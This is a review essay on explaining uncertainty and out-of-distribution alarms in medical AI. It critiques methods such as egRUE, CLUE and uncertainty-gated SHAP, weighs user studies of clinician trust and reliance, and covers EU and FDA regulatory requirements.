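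The repair can also change what a feature means. For a prompt that leads GPT-2 to predict "American", Lim and colleagues added up how much the three most important features favoured words for nationalities over other words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the repaired one, although the features' activations were exactly the same. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that preserving activations does not guarantee that meanings are preserved. Any names given to the features from familiar examples would need checking again.

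This repair would be difficult to use in an OOD detector. It needs about 2,000 activations from the new distribution, and a hospital that receives one strange scan does not have them. The repair would leave SAID's score unchanged, because that score uses only the activity of the features. CAPS builds its concept vectors from the dictionary's directions, so the repair would alter the detector itself and might make unfamiliar scans look more typical. Lim and colleagues also tested only language models and the artificial network, so we don't yet know how well the repair works for image classifiers.

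### Uncertain predictions have unstable explanations

The problem extends beyond dictionaries to methods such as SHAP, which assign an importance to each input feature. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) estimated epistemic uncertainty mainly from disagreement between ensemble members, then added a little noise to each input and checked whether the features kept their order of importance. On data about wine, beans and rice, explanations were much less stable for the most uncertain third of predictions than for the rest.

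A user can therefore use the uncertainty to predict which explanations will be stable. When Mikriukov and colleagues kept only the less uncertain half of a set of noisy inputs, 99.6% of the explanations for beans were stable, compared with about 81% for the full set. For rice the share rose from about 88% to 100%, but for wine it rose only from about 65% to 73.5%. They attribute the smaller gain for wine to subjective quality ratings, which make the classifier somewhat uncertain about all inputs.

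They also conclude that uncertain predictions have less faithful explanations, because deleting the features that SHAP ranked highest changed those predictions less. This evidence is weaker because a prediction with low uncertainty is often far from the boundary between classes, so deleting almost any feature might move it a long way. Deleting random features from the same inputs would have shown whether the difference came from the faithfulness of the explanations or from this distance, but the comparison groups differ only in how uncertain the inputs are.

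For images, Mikriukov and colleagues report a correlation of −1.0 between uncertainty and stability, calculated from averages at seven noise levels. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases would give the same result, so the correlation does not show that uncertainty can identify which individual images have unreliable explanations. All of these experiments also test feature-importance explanations of the classifier's answer, not concept explanations or explanations of an OOD alarm.

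Mikriukov and colleagues suggest skipping the explanation when uncertainty is high, or switching to a more thorough method that takes more computation. Skipping saves computation in routine use, but if a hospital used epistemic uncertainty as its OOD score, the staff would get explanations for the accepted scans but not for those that raised an alarm. A more thorough method can average out some of the instability, but it cannot correct a dictionary that lacks the right directions or identify a disease the classifier never learned.

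## How clinicians and other users act on explained uncertainty

Even a faithful explanation of an uncertainty score is of little use unless it helps people make better decisions. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, August 2026) reports a small test of this with medical experts. Its method, egRUE, explains uncertainty using the input's own features, such as age or smoking, so nobody has to learn or name any concepts.

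### How egRUE divides up the uncertainty

egRUE uses the classifier's encoder, the part that condenses an input into a short list of internal features:

1. Train a decoder to rebuild the input from those internal features.
2. For a new input, measure how far each rebuilt value is from the true one. The decoder should do badly on inputs unlike its training data.
3. Estimate how much each input feature matters to the prediction by averaging the output's sensitivity to it over many training examples. Scale these importances so that they add up to one.
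4. Multiply each feature's error by its importance and add up the products.

If $\hat x_j$ is the rebuilt value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is its importance, then

$$\text{uncertainty}(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\, |x_j - \hat x_j|$$

Suppose the decoder's errors are 0.5 for smoking and 0.4 for diet, and the importances are 0.9 and 0.1. Smoking contributes 0.45 and diet 0.04, so the uncertainty is 0.49. The two errors are similar, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from smoking because the prediction hardly depends on diet.

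Wang and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whom a classifier wrongly labelled as having lung cancer. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no entry for smoking is not enough, because one must know how much the man smokes.

The oncologist's comment is sensible for lung cancer, but the explanation does not establish it. A contribution of 0.48 means that the decoder reconstructed "smoker" poorly and that the prediction is sensitive to smoking, not that the model would be more certain if it knew the number of cigarettes. Sex contributed half as much as smoking, yet no doctor would measure it in more detail as a result. To test the oncologist's idea, one could train a model on the amount smoked and check whether the uncertainty falls.

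egRUE was also a strong detector. On retinal scans showing classes absent from training, it had an AUROC of 97.7%, while the next-best method had 73.4%. However, those scans came from a different collection than the training data. When scans from that collection showed familiar classes, egRUE separated them from the training collection almost as well, with an AUROC of 96.1%. It therefore seems to have responded mainly to the change of collection, and a hospital using it might get alarms for every scan from a new machine.

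Wang and colleagues also prove that the classifier's error lies between two multiples of the uncertainty. The proof assumes a network with linear units and invertible layers, so it does not cover the networks people use in practice.

### Five experts and nine blood cells

In the user study, five medical experts each looked at nine images of blood cells. The classifier was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and stated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation, which highlighted parts of the image, and reported whether it had increased, decreased or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

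When they saw only the score, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After seeing the explanation, they tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that had high uncertainty. Wang and colleagues call this an improvement in calibrated trust, meaning confidence moved in the right direction. But they did not ask the experts to decide again, so we don't know whether any of the 12 wrong agreements would have changed.

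The study also had no control group. An expert who looks at a cell a second time may notice something new even without an explanation. A fairer test would give some experts a second look with only the score. It would also include correct predictions with high uncertainty, because a doctor who receives many false alarms needs to recognize them.

Wrong predictions with low uncertainty are the most dangerous, because the score gives no warning. For these predictions, the explanation had mixed effects, and it increased confidence in four of 15 responses. In all four, the experts said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues present this match as reassuring, but it seems to me to make the result more worrying.

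An expert who is unsure about the shape of a nucleus may see that nucleus highlighted, conclude that the model is using the right feature, and trust a wrong answer more.

### Earlier ways to trace uncertainty to features

Other methods had already explained uncertainty through input features. In 2020, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, proposed searching for a similar input about which the model would be more certain. With a generative model that turns a short code $z$ into a realistic input $x_z$, the method minimizes

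$$\text{uncertainty}(x_z) + \text{distance}(x_z, x)$$

The difference between $x$ and the result shows what made the model uncertain, such as a missing stroke in a badly written digit. A weak generative model can mislead the user because it also changes details it cannot reproduce, whether or not they caused uncertainty. There can be several ways to reduce the uncertainty, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) produces a varied set of them.

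Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE's examples help people predict when a model will be uncertain. Graduate students in machine learning saw one case about which a model was uncertain and a similar one about which it was certain, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time with CLUE's examples, 62% with either random examples or ones that other people had chosen, and 53% with examples based on the model's sensitivity to each feature. The study did not test whether CLUE would help them make better decisions about a patient or a defendant.

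An explanation of a prediction can miss the source of its uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one feature determines the average outcome and another determines how much outcomes vary. Ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to the feature that sets the average. Watson and colleagues instead divide the prediction's entropy among the features, so the feature that controls the variation gets credit too.

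Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. If $e_{m,i}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction of network $m$, the contribution of features $i$ and $j$ to the variance of the predictions is

$$R_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m(e_{m,i},\, e_{m,j})$$

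Suppose two networks predict a patient's risk from smoking and age. In network A, smoking contributes 2 and age 3, for a total of 5. In network B, smoking contributes 6 and age 1, for a total of 7. The variance of the two predictions is 1, and it divides up as follows:

| | Smoking | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 4 | −2 |
| Age | −2 | 1 |

The networks differ a lot in how much weight they give to smoking and a little in how much they give to age. The negative entries arise because the network that gives more weight to smoking gives less to age, so the differences partly cancel.

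A user would probably want one number per feature, and Bley and colleagues offer two ways to get it. Keeping only the diagonal gives 4 for smoking and 1 for age. Adding up each row gives 2 for smoking and −1 for age, which sum to the variance. Age therefore increases the uncertainty under the first method and reduces it under the second, although both describe the same two networks.

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) divides the uncertainty about an image among its pixels in a single backward pass. The method requires every contribution to be positive, so its maps cannot show this kind of cancellation.

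### Three outcomes that studies often mix up

Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who accepts every answer is also right in 80 cases and catches none of the 20 errors. An explanation that only makes the doctor trust the system more leaves accuracy at 80%, but one that leads the doctor to correct ten of the errors while still accepting the right answers raises it to 90%.

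Stated trust is what people say about the system or about their confidence in it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Decision accuracy is how often the final decision is right. It can stay low even when people reject wrong advice, because they may not know the correct answer either.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared bare and explained confidence numbers in a fact-checking experiment. Each of 208 crowdworkers judged eight claims with the help of a language model, which gave a verdict and a certainty percentage. One group got only these. Another also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of the uncertainty that pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. All participants could open the two documents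 behind the verdict, and they chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives results for what appears to be the same experiment. These are the participants' average confidence ratings for their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Information shown | AI correct | AI incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty number only | 5.86 | 5.70 |
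| Number and explanation of the verdict | 5.81 | 5.59 |
| Number and explanation of the uncertainty | 5.80 | 5.76 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI. A high certainty number raised their confidence. These ratings can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, because someone who firmly rejects a wrong AI verdict would also report high confidence.

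The participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations opened the documents less often, but returned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate. In an early version of the task, people mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a time limit. People with enough time may therefore have less use for explanations than the main experiment suggests.

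### More confidence without more accuracy

In several studies, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had gone up. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that figure also held for these questions, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer.

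*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI system with sixteen specialists in kidney disease and obstetrics. They were significantly more confident with the system than without it, but not significantly more accurate. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. It also compared an explained AI with no AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

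Showing uncertainty can increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2. This is good if the outlines deserved more trust and the physicians used the saved time well. An average rating cannot show whether trust rose for accurate outlines and fell for poor ones.

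Low trust may not protect people from bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a test in which 20 radiology residents recommended next steps for 15 artificial breast-imaging cases. They were right 84.0% of the time when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not, even though they rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at 2, compared with 4 for the others. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. If the early-stage group was the same size, its accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. The comparison has no unaided cases, so some of this gap may reflect help from the good estimates rather than harm from the bad ones.

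Confidence numbers may fail to improve people's accuracy because people and the AI find the same cases hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this explanation for an experiment in which the numbers changed participants' reliance on the AI but did not improve their decisions. Participants also struggled with the cases where the AI reported low confidence. A radiologist who receives an alarm about a rare disease could have the same difficulty.

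More detail about uncertainty can even hinder users. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied bar charts of how much each feature contributed to a prediction when some measurements were noisy. Displaying the uncertainty of each bar helped people understand the system, but slowed them down and did not improve their decisions. Giving less weight to the noisy features improved trust and decisions. Similarly, *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as simply right or wrong.

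Results from medical imaging look better, but they mainly concern explanations of diagnoses, and explaining why a scan looks unfamiliar might have a different effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. In another, it rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the review credits AI assistance that included explanations, so the predictions may account for most of that gain.

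### Reasons or validation?

Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in its intended use, which matters more than an explanation of each answer.

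Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that explanations of single cases can give false reassurance. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray a model used, but not what it used there. A doctor who sees something relevant in that area may assume that the model used it too. Ghassemi and her colleagues think explanations can still help developers find faults in a system, but recommend thorough validation as the basis for trusting it with patients. Their concern fits the four responses in the egRUE study, in which experts became more confident in wrong predictions because the explanations matched their own thoughts.

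The argument for explanations is that a doctor has to decide about one patient, but validation measures only average performance. Antorán and colleagues suggest that a doctor who knew which features the model flagged as anomalous could focus on them. This argument is especially strong for unfamiliar inputs, because a validation study covers only the kinds of case it included. A system with 95% accuracy on adult scans may be useless for a child's scan, and the accuracy figure would not show this.

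The hospital can also validate the detector by measuring how often it flags children's scans, but this works only for unfamiliar inputs that someone anticipated and collected. For other unfamiliar inputs, an explanation of the uncertainty might help, but concept explanations tend to be less faithful when inputs fall outside the model's usual range.

Later research has focused less on whether to give an explanation and more on whether the user can check it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2023 finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than blindly accepting it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that, in question answering, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between the user's answer and the AI's by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted switching. By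 this standard, "no pyloric opening" is a good reason, though confirming that the opening is absent does not show that the detector relied on its absence.

Other results support the sceptics. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* also cites a randomized study from 2023 in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. It also notes that interfaces that make people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer reduce over-reliance, but users find them less convenient.

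Some clinicians ask for validation data. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted to know the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the gold standard used to measure them before trusting it. Others gained confidence when the tool agreed with their reading, but if doctors trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it will not help them when they are wrong.

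### What regulators require

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, give information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

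These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that included many medical devices under the original Act.

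Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires an uncertainty score, let alone one with readable parts. A confidence number with clear instructions might satisfy Article 13 if users could interpret it correctly. Article 14 gives a stronger reason to detect unfamiliar inputs, since an overseer can hardly notice anomalies without some way to find them, but it lets the provider choose the method.

Medical regulators focus on monitoring performance. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts issued principles for good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should monitor deployed models and manage risks such as changes in the data. The principles are not binding, and they do not include raising an alarm on each unfamiliar scan. A hospital could follow them by reviewing error rates every month.

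In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they have established the system's performance. It also asks for an indication of how confident the system is in its output. This is guidance rather than law, and an applicant could meet the first request with an opaque distance and the second with a calibrated probability.
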